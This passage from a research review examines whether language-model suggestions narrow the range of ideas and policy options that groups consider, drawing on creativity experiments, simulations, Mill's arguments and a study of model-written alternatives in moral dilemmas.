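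Pooling knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. If a model suggested every first idea as often as people do, ten sessions would on average cover as many categories as ten randomly chosen people. GPT-4o's first ideas must therefore be concentrated on fewer options than people's. Post-training is a plausible reason, but the experiment cannot confirm this because it did not include a base version of GPT-4o. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces a related failure to post-training. The models it tested could describe a range of answers and how common each should be, but did not reproduce that range when asked repeatedly for a single answer.

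In tests by Deng and colleagues, raising the temperature did little to increase variety, even though sharpening works much like lowering it. Going from 1 to 1.5 increased the number of combinations only from 89 to 97, and at 2 the output was often incoherent.

The newer GPT-5.6 Sol produced less varied ideas. They covered 68 combinations, and the first ideas from ten sessions covered only 4.2 categories on average. Ten identical ideas would have covered three, because every idea belongs to three categories. The result is strong, but it concerns a single type of product, and every session without a persona received the same request. People in a real organisation would phrase their requests differently and mention different circumstances, which could make the answers more varied.

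### What people do with the suggestions

The model's repetition matters because people find it difficult to move far from its suggestions. This is due to fixation, the tendency to stay close to an example one has just seen, which psychologists documented long before language models existed. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which product developers who had seen existing products came up with fewer and less novel ideas. They also cite an experiment by Galinsky and colleagues (2008) in which people borrowed from examples even though they had been told not to.

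AI-generated examples can have a similar effect. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) describes a design experiment by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues (2024) in which participants worked with the image generator Midjourney, with Google Image Search or without any aid. The Midjourney group produced less varied and less original designs than the other two groups, and often imitated parts of the generated images. People using image search could look at examples too, so the result suggests that something about the generated images, or how people used them, made fixation worse.

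Fixation makes a group's ideas converge when its members see similar examples, which is more likely when they all ask the same model. If ten people each see a different example and stay close to it, their ideas may remain quite different.

Telling people to be more original may not help much. Deng and colleagues asked 83 people to write ten short ideas and then revise each one to be as different as possible from their first version. They added 1.04 new categories per idea, almost the same as people who weren't given the instruction. A similar procedure raised GPT-4o's rate from 1.02 to 1.35.

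People may also stop looking once they have a suggestion that seems good enough. Mikeda (2026), in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss*, cites research in which users were reluctant to challenge a model's first answer if it was good. She also argues that people often consult a model before they have worked out what they want, so they type a general request and get one of the model's most common answers.

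This theory is plausible, but Mikeda based it on other people's studies and did not test it in an experiment. Most participants in Anderson and colleagues' experiment had ideas of their own before they turned to ChatGPT, yet the group's ideas still ended up more alike. Accepting the first suggestion therefore cannot be necessary for convergence, although it probably increases it.

Finally, people can't easily judge how original their idea is. An officer may think a model's suggestion to turn empty offices into winter hostels is new, with no way of knowing that six colleagues received it the same morning. Mikeda points out that current chat interfaces don't help users find out whether others would get similar results. The evidence that this misjudgment causes convergence is mostly indirect. Researchers could test it directly by showing some users how common their idea is and checking whether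 they change it.

### Why each person gains while the group loses variety

Even people who know about the problem may have little reason to stop using the model. Suppose ten people each prepare a proposal and start with 10 points. Each person who uses the model gains 3 points through better writing and less work, but also removes an unusual option from the group's pool, which lowers all ten people's scores, including their own, by half a point.

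| One person's payoff | None of the other nine uses the model | All of the other nine use it |
|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 10 | 5.5 |
| Uses the model | 12.5 | 8 |

Each person gains 2.5 points by using the model, whatever the others do. But if everyone uses it, each ends up with 8 points instead of 10. The size of the group matters because each person's use imposes a loss on every member. In a group of five, each person's use would take a total of 2.5 points from the group and add 3, so everyone would be better off if they all used it.

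Experiments support parts of this explanation. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that help from a shared AI agent improved individual work and reduced effort, but collective diversity fell as more people adopted the agent. Such experiments measure how much variety a group loses, but not the value of that variety, which the table also requires. The table also leaves out rewards for standing out. A competition for the most unusual proposal would give people a reason to avoid the model's usual answers, if they could tell which answers were usual.

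The harm could also grow over time. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) analyses a game in which AI makes work cheaper for each user, but the AI's output gets worse as more people use it. The decline comes from model collapse, in which models perform worse after training on too much AI-generated text.

Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, used simulations to study what happens when people keep learning from one another. In each round, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person they can find. Most do worse than that person, but a few happen to do better, and the next round builds on their success. Each person's new skill is a random draw:

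$$z_{\text{new}} \sim \text{Gumbel}(z_{\text{best}} - e,\; s)$$

Here *z*-best is the skill of the person they copy, *e* is the typical copying error and *s* is how widely the results vary. The Gumbel distribution is a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the high side. AI reduces both *e* and *s*. In the main comparison, using AI as a complement, which means asking for suggestions but doing most of the work oneself, lowers *e* by 20 percent and *s* by 5 percent. Both fall by 50 percent when people use AI as a substitute and let it produce most of the result.

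A short calculation shows why substitution can help individuals and hold back the group. If all *N* people in a group use AI in the same way, the average person's new skill differs from the previous best by −*e* + 0.58*s*. The new best differs from it by −*e* + *s*(0.58 + ln *N*) on average. The spread counts for much more in the second expression because the group's progress depends on its most successful member. With 100 people, and illustrative values of 4 for *e* and 1 for *s* without AI, the results are:

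| Compared with the previous best | No AI | Complement | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | −3.4 | −2.7 | −1.7 |
| New best person | +1.2 | +1.7 | +0.6 |

In simulations by Zhong and colleagues, the average person does best in any single round when using AI as a substitute, but the group improves only about a third as fast as it would using AI as a complement. Populations that used AI as a complement started behind and overtook the others after 18 rounds.

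People in the simulations also copied the AI habits of others who were currently more skilled. When anyone could copy anyone else, everyone ended up using the substitution approach. The complement approach could prevail only if people learned mostly within their own group, which gave the more varied groups time to pull ahead. In one simulation with 1,000 people in three groups, having 85 percent of contacts within the group was enough. With different settings, it took more than 90 percent.

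Zhong and colleagues built the assumption that AI reduces variety into their simulations, so the results are not evidence that it does. They also acknowledge that the underlying model of learning has had little direct testing, and that real people may use several AI systems or learn faster with AI. The simulations are also hard to apply to value-laden decisions because they measure everyone's success on a single scale of skill. Council members who disagree about how to weigh safety against freedom have no such scale, so they cannot use the results to estimate how much they would lose if some options never came up.

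## When has AI assistance left a group's ideas as varied, or more so?

In most of the experiments that found homogenization, people worked alone and researchers pooled their ideas afterwards. Members of a real council read each other's proposals, which can narrow the range of ideas even without AI. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews evidence that people's opinions converge, and that people become more overconfident, once they can see one another's answers. A group that uses AI could therefore produce less varied ideas than the same people working alone without it, but more varied ideas than the same group sharing ideas without it.

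Several experiments found no narrowing, or even an increase in variety, with ordinary models that nobody had set up to protect it.

### AI ideas in a chain of human ones

In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025) asked 844 volunteers for creative uses for everyday objects, such as a tyre or a bottle. Before submitting an idea, each person ranked a set of examples by creativity. In the control condition, these were the six most recent ideas from earlier participants, so each new idea could influence the ones that followed. In the other conditions, a few or many of the examples came from ChatGPT-3.5, with or without a label saying so. Each chain of ideas ended after 20 responses, and a new one began from a starting set of human ideas.

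The ideas in the control condition grew more alike. The typical distance between them (cosine distance multiplied by 100) fell by 0.39 points with each step, or about 7 points over a whole chain. With many AI examples, the change per step was higher than in the control condition by 0.53 points without labels and 0.57 with them. The distance therefore rose by less than 0.2 points per step, so the AI ideas may have done more to stop the convergence than to make ideas steadily more varied.

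Overall diversity was also higher with many AI examples. A diversity score drawn at random from that condition would be higher than one drawn at random from the control condition nearly two times in three. A few AI examples made a small difference when unlabeled and no clear difference when labeled. The AI examples had no detectable effect on how original people's ideas were.

Ashkinaze and colleagues think the AI ideas interrupted a group that was settling on a few themes. That seems plausible, but they didn't test whether human ideas from outside the chain would have the same effect. A council might get the same benefit by reading proposals from another city.

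The different comparison groups largely explain how this result can be consistent with Doshi and Hauser's. Doshi and Hauser's unaided writers saw no examples, whereas Ashkinaze's control participants saw six. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a council's proposals have a diversity score of 0.75 when members work alone, 0.60 when they read each other's drafts, and 0.68 when they read a mixture of drafts and AI suggestions. Reading the mixture would then reduce diversity compared with working alone but increase it compared with reading only colleagues' drafts. The right baseline is whatever the council would have done without the model. Everyone in Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment saw examples, so it doesn't show how the AI conditions compare with people working alone.

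Their participants also could not question ChatGPT or ask it for more. They encountered its ideas much as people encounter AI-written text online, which the researchers suggest may affect diversity differently from working with a chatbot.

### Suggestions that people mostly left alone

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) used the same objects, but its participants did not see one another's ideas. The researchers randomly assigned 460 people to get no help, seven suggested uses from GPT-4o, or seven general strategies for thinking of uses. Everyone had two minutes for each of three objects, then played a computer game for a minute and did a final round without help.

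In the first three rounds, ideas varied about as much from person to person in all three conditions. Kumar and colleagues had expected the suggested uses to make people's ideas more alike. One reason they offer for why this didn't happen is that many people seem to have preferred their own ideas. They submitted about five ideas per round despite seeing seven, and their ideas scored almost half a point lower for originality, on a five-point scale, than GPT-4o's suggestions.

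The other reason is that people saw different suggestions. The program drew each person's seven at random from a pool of 20 for each object, so any two people shared only about 2.5 suggestions on average, compared with all seven if everyone had received the same list. People who ask a chatbot separately probably fall in between, since its answers vary but often repeat the same few ideas.

The test could also have missed a small loss of variety. Kumar and colleagues repeatedly drew seven ideas and took the median of the 21 distances between them. If two of the seven are identical, only one distance drops to zero and the median hardly moves. The result is therefore weak evidence against an effect as small as the average effect de Rooij and Biskjaer found.

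In the final round, people who had earlier received strategies gave less original ideas, and were more similar as a group, than people who had never had help. Those given suggested uses showed no clear drop in originality or in the range of their own ideas. So in this experiment, advice on how to think had a more lasting effect than ready-made answers, although the final round came only a few minutes later and covered just one more object.

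More recent work suggests that people adopt much more of what a model writes when they can use it freely. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, ran one experiment with 200 people writing short stories and another with 400 writing product pitches. Half of each group could chat with GPT-5 Mini. Among those with access, 91 percent of the story writers and 83 percent of the pitch writers asked for at least one complete draft. The drafts were very similar to each other, but people revised them heavily, and the final texts were much more varied. By most measures, these final texts were still more alike than those written without AI.

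People who had more experience with AI relied more on its suggestions and wrote more similar texts. The low uptake in Kumar and colleagues' experiment may therefore be a poor guide to what happens once people use a model routinely.

### Why a few AI ideas can add variety

A short calculation shows how the same model could make a group's ideas either more or less varied. Suppose that a share *a* of the group's ideas comes from the model and the rest from people. If someone picks two ideas from a large pool, their average similarity is

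$$\bar{s} = (1-a)^2 s_{pp} + 2a(1-a)\,s_{pm} + a^2 s_{mm}$$

*s*-pp is the average similarity between two people's ideas, *s*-mm between two of the model's ideas, and *s*-pm between a person's idea and one of the model's. In the table, the values for *s*-pp (0.221) and *s*-mm (0.414, for GPT-4) are Terwiesch and colleagues' measurements for product ideas. The two values for *s*-pm are invented.

| Share of ideas from the model | Average similarity if *s*-pm is 0.221 | Average similarity if *s*-pm is 0.15 |
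|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.221 | 0.221 |
| 20% | 0.229 | 0.206 |
| 50% | 0.269 | 0.234 |
| 80% | 0.345 | 0.322 |
| 100% | 0.414 | 0.414 |

In the middle column, the model's ideas resemble people's ideas as much as people's resemble each other. Using any of the model's ideas makes the group's ideas more uniform, but when 20 percent come from the model, the change is so small that an experiment could easily miss it. In the last column, the model's ideas are less like people's. The group's ideas then become more varied as long as less than about 42 percent come from the model. Above that share, the similarity among the model's ideas outweighs their difference from people's.

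Ashkinaze and colleagues' chains may resemble the last column, because the human examples were becoming more similar while ChatGPT's came from outside the chain. The calculation is only a rough guide to such cases because it assumes that people either copy an idea or ignore it, but they also adapt suggestions and think of new ideas in response.

### Stories that pass through a network

The balance can also change over time. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) ran three networks, each a grid of 25 positions, for 25 rounds. In each round, the writer at every position chose a neighbour's story, elaborated on it and passed it on. All three networks started from the same story, in which a man called John cannot find his door key because his cat is playing with it inside. The first network had 625 people who each wrote once,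 the second had 625 calls to GPT-4o, and the third had 254 people and 371 calls.

In the first five rounds, the AI-only network had the most varied stories, while the mixed network's were about as varied as the human network's. The AI-only stories then increasingly turned to outer space and dreams and became somewhat less varied. The mixed network gained 0.098 on a diversity scale from 0 to 1 and ended with the most varied stories, a result that a five-round experiment would have missed.

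Shiiku and colleagues attribute the change to a difference in how people and GPT-4o treated the stories. People tended to keep John, the cat and the key, while GPT-4o often replaced them with something new. This also helps explain why the human network had the lowest diversity on average, since its writers all stayed close to the same story. People who started from different stories might have produced a much more varied set.

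The experiment has two important weaknesses. Judging by the numbers of people and calls, it appears to have run only one network per condition, so chance events could have shaped a network's whole course. The diversity score also compares the words in the stories, so new vocabulary can raise it even if the plot stays the same. The mixed network's stories became more varied, but raters did not find them more creative than the human network's. The average ratings were 2.3 out of 5 for the mixed network, 2.5 for the human network and 3.6 for GPT-4o alone.

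A larger follow-up by the same team, *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity* (2026), involved 1,363 people and 7,865 AI bots. Mixed networks again produced the most varied stories. The people in these networks also wrote more varied stories than people in human-only networks, so the bots' own contributions cannot account for the whole difference.

In their review *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) argue from such experiments that diversity depends on which people and models make up a group, in what proportions, and how they connect. The review shares an author with both network experiments. It also describes a study by Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) in which AI clearly added an option. Three AI players that had learned by trial and error joined the first generation of a problem-solving game. They introduced a strategy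 that only one person in 600 had found alone, and it survived four later, all-human generations.

Passing ideas on can also spread an AI system's bias. In another experiment that Youngblood and colleagues describe, by Glickman and Sharot (2025), a program learned from human judgments, 53 percent of which leaned one way. The program leaned the same way 65 percent of the time, and new participants who interacted with it moved from 50 to 61 percent. The bias did not grow in a comparable chain of people.

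### Faster agreement on a good answer

A group's ideas may also become more alike because it has found a good one. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) had groups guess a hidden word, such as "compass", and scored each guess by how close it was in meaning. Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses. In three conditions, a new player took each round and saw only the best guess so far. The players were all human, all Gemini 2.5 Flash, or a random mix of the two. In a fourth condition, one person played all ten rounds.

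Mixed groups came closest to the hidden words. Their best scores in each round averaged 88, compared with 65 for Gemini alone, and human groups fell in between. The mixed groups' advantage was mainly speed, since the human groups caught up in the last two rounds.

However, the mixed groups tried fewer different words than human groups or one person playing the whole game. About 58 of every 100 guesses in a mixed group's game were distinct, compared with 86 for one person and 37 for Gemini alone.

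Some of that narrowing is expected in a successful search, since a group close to the hidden word has good reason to concentrate on related words. The human groups' guesses also became less varied over time. Gemini's narrowing when it played alone is harder to defend because it didn't lead to a good answer. In 99 percent of rounds, Gemini stayed close to the previous best guess, even when that guess was poor, and its scores levelled off after the fifth round.

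People in mixed groups made a larger share of unique guesses than people in human groups, so the repetition in mixed groups probably came mainly from Gemini. Some of it may also have occurred because new players did not know which words others had already tried, whereas someone playing alone could remember their own guesses. A council has no agreed score for judging whether its members have found a good policy or simply stopped looking.

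### What people leave to the model

The type of task does not fully explain why some experiments find narrowing and others do not. Both Ashkinaze and Kumar asked for unusual uses of objects, which is an open-ended task. De Rooij and Biskjaer found weaker homogenization for tasks of this kind than for more defined problems. But *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) reports that a model's suggestions constrained people's ideas for unusual uses, while their product ideas remained diverse.

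Which part of the work people hand over may matter more. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, compared 61,565 programs from 285 contests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, between 2019 and mid-2026. After ChatGPT appeared, programs for the same contest became more alike in their literal code. For example, many programs need an arbitrary number to make their random steps repeatable, and by May 2026 nearly 92 percent of those that set one used 42. But Burtch found no clear narrowing in how people approached the problems. He suggests that contestants still chose the method themselves but let the model fill in details they cared less about.

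This result calls for caution, partly because contests reward people for beating others, which gives them a reason to try something different. Burtch also estimated how much AI-written code each contest contained, and contests with more of it had slightly more similar approaches, although this link was about half as strong as the one with similarity in the code itself.

If his explanation is right, two council officers could use the same model with quite different effects on the range of options considered. One has already decided to propose a rent subsidy and asks the model to draft the scheme, so the details may closely resemble everyone else's. The other asks the model what the council should do about homelessness, so the options themselves come from the model.

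## When is a narrower range of options a loss in decisions about values?

An officer who lets a model supply the options for tackling homelessness may leave the council with fewer of them to debate. But most of the evidence for such narrowing comes from stories, toys and new uses for a tyre. Applying it to ethics and public policy takes an argument with three premises:

1. Models offer a narrow range of options on questions about values.
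2. People adopt much of what models offer.
3. Later stages, such as public consultation or debate, do not restore the missing options.

If all three are true, whoever makes the final decision chooses from a narrower range of options than they would have had without the model. The missing options may or may not have been worth having.

### Does each premise hold?

Results for product ideas can't establish how narrow a model's answers are on moral and political questions. The text that models learn from contains plenty of moral disagreement, which could make their answers more varied. But Karouzos and colleagues found that post-training can remove much of that variety, even on contested topics. Tests on moral dilemmas and policy work provide more direct evidence.

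Jo and Raghavan's writers relied on the model far more than Kumar and colleagues' participants did. People may hold on to a moral conviction more firmly than to an idea for a toy. However, officers often draft options on subjects they have no strong convictions about, such as zoning rules.

The experiments on stories and toys have little bearing on the third premise, because nobody consulted the public about the toys. An invented example shows how much this stage matters. Suppose each of ten officers, working alone, has a 10 percent chance of proposing a zoning change. If the model never suggests that change and each officer uses its list unchanged 60 percent of the time, the chance falls to 4 percent.

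| Share of missing options that consultation restores | Zoning change still missing, without the model | Zoning change still missing, with the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 66% |
| Half | 17% | 33% |
| Nine in ten | 3% | 7% |

A very good consultation would make the model's effect small, but real consultations can omit options too. Haringey, a London borough, consulted residents on a plan to cut council tax relief by 18 to 22 percent for all claimants. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2014), the consultation mentioned no other option. LAG's *R (Moseley) v Haringey LBC*, a case summary, notes that the council presented the cut as an inevitable result of lower central government funding. The council could instead have raised council tax, spent less on services or used its reserves. In 2014, the UK Supreme Court unanimously declared the consultation unlawful but did not order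 a new one because that would have been disproportionate.

Group debate can also fail to bring out what only one member knows. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (Smaldino, Moser and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which students chose a candidate from a pool. Members had different information about the candidates, but most discussed only what others had already shared, so the unshared information did not affect the choice. An unusual option that one councillor has in mind could go unmentioned in the same way.

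### What changes when people disagree about values

A company that overlooks a good toy can at least compare its sales with those of its competitors, but a council has no similar measure of whether it decided well. Judging the procedure instead, for example by asking whether the debate was open and well informed, may not help. *Does this democracy work?* argues that it is just as hard to judge how well a democratic procedure tracks justice as it is to judge the resulting decisions. So a council could lose an important option without any later sign that something had gone wrong.

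The loss may also fall mainly on one group. In the following invented example, three groups rate three policies from 0 to 10.

| Option | People sleeping outside | Neighbours | Other taxpayers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More shelter beds | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Rent subsidies | 6 | 6 | 4 | 5.3 |
| Permanent flats without conditions | 9 | 4 | 4 | 5.7 |

If nobody proposes permanent flats, the best available average falls by only about 0.3 points. But the best remaining option for people sleeping outside is worth 6 to them instead of 9. The average also gives each group equal weight, which people may disagree about.

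The options on a list can also affect which values people notice. If every proposal is for a shelter with a curfew, residents have equally little independence under all of them, so independence can't help anyone choose and may never come up. If a proposal for flats without conditions were added, the proposals would differ in how much independence they give residents. The business students who saw sample objectives about reputation then overlooked other objectives, which provides some indirect support for this, although they were not choosing policies.

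*Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (2026) considers companies that adopt practices from one another. It distinguishes differences between companies from differences in how well the available practices would suit a particular company. If every practice would suit that company equally well, comparing more of them cannot improve its choice. Similarly, a council with members from every part of the city can still have little to choose between if they all make the same kind of proposal.

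### Mill on hearing the other side

The philosopher John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) makes the best-known case for hearing a wide range of views. Mill argued that a silenced opinion may be true, and that even a true belief becomes a "dead dogma" if nobody challenges it. More often, he thought, opposing opinions each contain part of the truth. His political examples include property versus equality and liberty versus discipline. Someone who hears only one side will probably give too little weight to whatever the other side protects.

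This is why Mill thought people should encourage the minority opinion on such questions, not just tolerate it. The minority opinion represents what he called "the neglected interests", the part of human well-being most likely to get less than its share. For the council, this suggests that the number of options matters less than whether any of them serves people whom the usual options overlook.

Mill also thought that people should hear arguments from those "who actually believe them", because an opponent's summary rarely conveys their full force. A model's paragraph in favour of unconditional housing would therefore be a poor substitute for hearing from someone who has slept outside. But if no real opponents exist, Mill wanted people to imagine them and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could find, and a model could help with that.

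Mill was mainly concerned with opinions that law or social pressure suppressed, whereas an option missing from a model's list may have no opponents. His argument still applies in part, because he considered the quiet suppression of half the truth more dangerous than open conflict. People who hear only one side may not notice mistakes that hearing the other side would let them correct.

### Do diverse groups find better answers?

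Mill's argument is partly about fairness to neglected interests. Another argument for variety is that it helps groups solve problems. Lu Hong and Scott Page reported in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) that randomly selected teams did better than teams of the best individual performers. Some political theorists have used this result to defend democracy against rule by experts.

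*Diversity and Democracy* (Holman, Berger and colleagues, 2018) explains the simulation behind the claim. The simulation arranges 2,000 possible solutions in a ring and gives each a random value of up to 100. Each problem-solver is a simple program with three numbers between 1 and 12. One with the numbers 3, 8 and 2 checks the solution three places ahead and moves there if it is better. It then tries eight places ahead, then two, and repeats the cycle until no step helps. Team members take turns, each starting where the last one got stuck.

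In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the simulation on 1,000 random rings. Random teams of nine reached an average value of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for teams of the nine best individual performers, and did better on 97.6 percent of the rings. The best performers often had the same numbers, so they tended to get stuck in the same places. On one ring, all nine had both 4 and 12.

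Hong and Page also presented a theorem to explain the result. In its corrected form, it requires all of these conditions:

- everyone ranks the solutions in the same way, with no ties and a single best solution;
- no problem-solver ever makes a solution worse, and trying again after getting stuck doesn't help;
- every problem-solver misses the best solution from at least one starting point;
- for every solution except the best, at least one problem-solver can find an improvement;
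- one problem-solver has the highest average performance;
- team members work in a relay, and the pool contains unlimited copies of each of them.

Under these conditions, a large enough team chosen at random will do better than an equally large team of the best performers from a much larger pool.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), objects that this theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. She imagines six problem-solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly select all six at least once, and the theorem's conditions guarantee that all six together find the best solution. Selecting the best 50 from 10,000 throws will almost certainly produce 50 copies of the best problem-solver, which do no better than one copy. A council choosing staff would not have identical copies of a candidate to choose from. Thompson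 also argues that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness. In her own runs, teams with the greatest possible diversity did worse than the median random team.

Grim and colleagues consider the original result sound within the model. They note that Page (2015) found a simple way around one of Thompson's objections, and that Kuehn (2017) concluded the others do little to undermine political theorists' use of the result. They report that some diverse teams regularly beat random ones. But they argue that the best performers on a random ring are not experts, because success on one ring does not predict success on another. When they gave neighbouring solutions similar values, so that skill could carry over to new problems, teams of experts usually beat diverse teams.

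*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) rejects the replies to Thompson and uses assumptions intended to be more realistic to derive the opposite result, that ability beats diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models are not reliable evidence of when it does.

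For value-laden decisions, the most important condition is that everyone ranks the solutions in the same way. Romaniega gives an example with four solutions, *a* to *d*, each better than the one before. One member can turn *a* into *b* and *c* into *d*, and another can turn *b* into *c*, so together they get from *a* to *d*. But if someone considers *c* worse than *b* and can block that step, the group stays at *b*, even if everyone agrees that *d* is best.

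The simulation is therefore more relevant when people share a goal, such as designing a shelter that prevents deaths from cold. It is much weaker evidence that people who want different things will decide better with more options.

### Keeping several options open for a time

Smaldino and colleagues argue more broadly that groups solve hard problems better with "transient diversity", meaning that they consider several solutions for a time before settling on one. An idea that looks weak at first may improve or combine well with another. In many simulations, groups found better solutions when something delayed agreement, such as infrequent contact, imperfect copying or mild stubbornness. However, these groups took longer to decide.

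Experiments with people give mixed support. In one game, groups combined ingredients to make more effective potions, and early choices could lead them into a dead end. More than half of the partly connected groups got past it, but none of the fully connected groups did. In a large study of other complex tasks, fully connected groups did best. Their members kept trying different strategies even though they could see one another's work, and a later experiment suggested that people do this to avoid repeating what others have tried. Officers who consult a model separately may find it harder to avoid such repetition, because they can't see what the model has suggested to their colleagues.

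The simulations also assume that people share goals and agree on which solutions are better. In a dispute about values, keeping options open may help in a different way, by giving the people affected time to hear about an option and argue for it.

A list of options that looks varied may not be enough. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (2026) tested temporary dissent in groups of AI models. The results with GPT-4o mini fitted the theory, but those with Gemini 2.5 Flash suggested that more varied answers help only if the models also revise their views. Similarly, a council would probably gain little from adding three token alternatives to a plan it has already settled on.

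### When narrowing does little harm

Even Mill called the gradual narrowing of opinion "at once inevitable and indispensable", because people stop disputing some questions once they have found a good answer. English towns once whipped vagrants, and a modern council loses nothing of value by leaving that off its list of options. But Mill also saw a drawback in agreement, since people who no longer have to defend a belief tend to forget the reasons for it.

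That defence of agreement depends on people having considered the alternatives. If a zoning change never comes up because a model rarely suggests it, nobody has rejected it for a good reason. A council can reasonably drop a plan that is illegal or costs ten times its budget, but people often disagree about which options are harmful. Some residents would consider a ban on camping in parks cruel, while others would consider it necessary for safety. Dropping the ban after a debate lets both groups make their case, which they can't do if it never appears on the list.

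A long list can also make it harder to choose. Psychologists call it choice overload when people choose worse, or put off choosing, because they have too many options. Comparing every pair of options takes ten comparisons for a list of five and 190 for a list of 20. Research on groups suggests a similar limit. Hemmatian and colleagues conclude that a greater variety of perspectives and methods helps up to a point, after which it mainly adds friction. In an experiment that Smaldino and colleagues describe, teams that couldn't communicate did best with a moderate mix of thinking styles and worst with the greatest mix. These findings concern differences between people, not the length of a list, so they are only indirect evidence for choice overload.

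Having too many options to consider is a good reason to shorten the list before the final vote, once people have had a chance to add to it. It is a weaker reason to start with a short list, especially if nobody knows what that list leaves out.

A model may not narrow the options any more than people would have without it. Officials can copy a neighbouring council's plan or follow a confident colleague. The Supreme Court ruled against Haringey eight years before ChatGPT appeared. Hemmatian and colleagues review research in which connected groups reliably reached agreement, but were right only if no small set of members had too much influence. If the officers would otherwise all have copied the next borough's plan, even a model that gave everyone the same five suggestions could widen their range.

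### A test for harmful narrowing

Narrowing can reasonably be counted as a loss when it leaves out an option that would have changed the decision, or one that some affected people would have preferred after learning what it would cost, whom it might harm and why others object to it. By this test, leaving out a fourth version of the same winter shelter would usually not be a loss, however much the list had shrunk.

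Leaving out an option can be a loss even if it would never have won a majority. People sleeping outside who would have preferred permanent flats lose the chance to argue for them if flats are left out, which is the kind of neglect that worried Mill. An option can also change a decision without being anyone's favourite. Nobody might support a cheap plan for single rooms, but the council could still learn from it that its shelter contract is overpriced.

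The test has two weaknesses. In a large city, somebody will prefer almost any option, so a council also has to consider how many people an omission affects and how seriously, and whether finding more options is worth the delay. A misleading proposal could also win votes and change the decision without improving it, so a change should count only if the people deciding would still support the new decision once they understood the proposal.

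To apply the test, a council could ask affected people for their own options before showing them the official list. It could then explain the consequences of any option missing from the list and ask whether they prefer that option to the listed ones. Councillors could say whether the missing option would change their vote. To find out whether a model caused the omission, the council would also need a comparable list that officers had prepared without a model.

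Haringey's consultation probably fails this test. Some residents facing a cut in their tax relief would very likely have preferred that the council use its reserves or raise council tax, even after hearing the drawbacks. Omitting those options would therefore be a loss for them, even if the council would have made the same cut after including them.

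## Which options do models offer in moral dilemmas?

Most research on models and moral dilemmas gives a model two options and records which one it picks. Such tests can show which values a model favours, but not whether it would have suggested anything else. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) had people and 15 models choose among four options in 307 dilemmas. They also compared new options written by models with ones written by people.

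A new option can change how people judge the existing ones. Choi and colleagues cite an experiment by Di Nucci (2013) on the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley by causing one person's death. About 67 percent of participants would cause that death when they had only the usual two options, compared with 39 percent when they could also sacrifice themselves.

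### One dilemma with four options

The collection, MoralAltDataset, has two parts. In 156 "advisor" dilemmas, a person faces a conflict that GPT-5 adapted from a film plot. In 151 "agent" dilemmas, an AI system must decide what to do, for example in healthcare. The agent dilemmas come from a set of 3,000 introduced in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025), and GPT-5 added detail to their short options.

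Choi and colleagues added two alternatives to the two conflicting options in each dilemma. A compromise alternative keeps at least one moral aim from each original option and gives a concrete rule for trading them off. A reframed alternative changes what the conflict is about by bringing in a new moral principle, a person or organisation that the original options ignored, or a different timescale or institution. Both must be realistic, ease the conflict without simply siding with one option, and fit into about 25 words.

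In an invented example, an outreach worker finds a man sleeping outside on a freezing night. The man refuses to go to the shelter because it doesn't admit dogs.

| Option | What the worker could do | Main value |
|---|---|---|
| A (original) | Have paramedics take him to hospital, even if he objects. | Protection |
| B (original) | Respect his refusal and leave him a warmer sleeping bag. | Freedom |
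| C (compromise) | Let him stay, check on him every hour, and call paramedics if he seems confused or the temperature drops below −5°C. | Wisdom |
| D (reframed) | Ask the shelter's manager to make an exception and admit the dog. | Cooperation |

Under the compromise, the man's refusal stands until his life is in danger. In the reframed alternative, the problem is the shelter's rule rather than the man's refusal. This option involves a manager, whom the first two options left out, and could fail if the manager says no.

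After half an hour of training, graduate students and people with graduate degrees wrote both alternatives for 164 of the dilemmas. GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143, and the researchers filtered out unsuitable ones.

### Who prefers GPT-5's alternatives?

Twenty-five people then chose among the four options, with five people judging each dilemma. Each model answered five differently worded prompts per dilemma, with the options shuffled. For both the people and each model, the most common of the five choices counted as the answer. The table shows how often that answer was one of the two alternatives.

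| Who chose | People wrote the alternatives | GPT-5 wrote the alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| 15 models, average | 41.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 90.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (smallest change) | 52.4% | 66.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B (largest change) | 23.2% | 74.8% |

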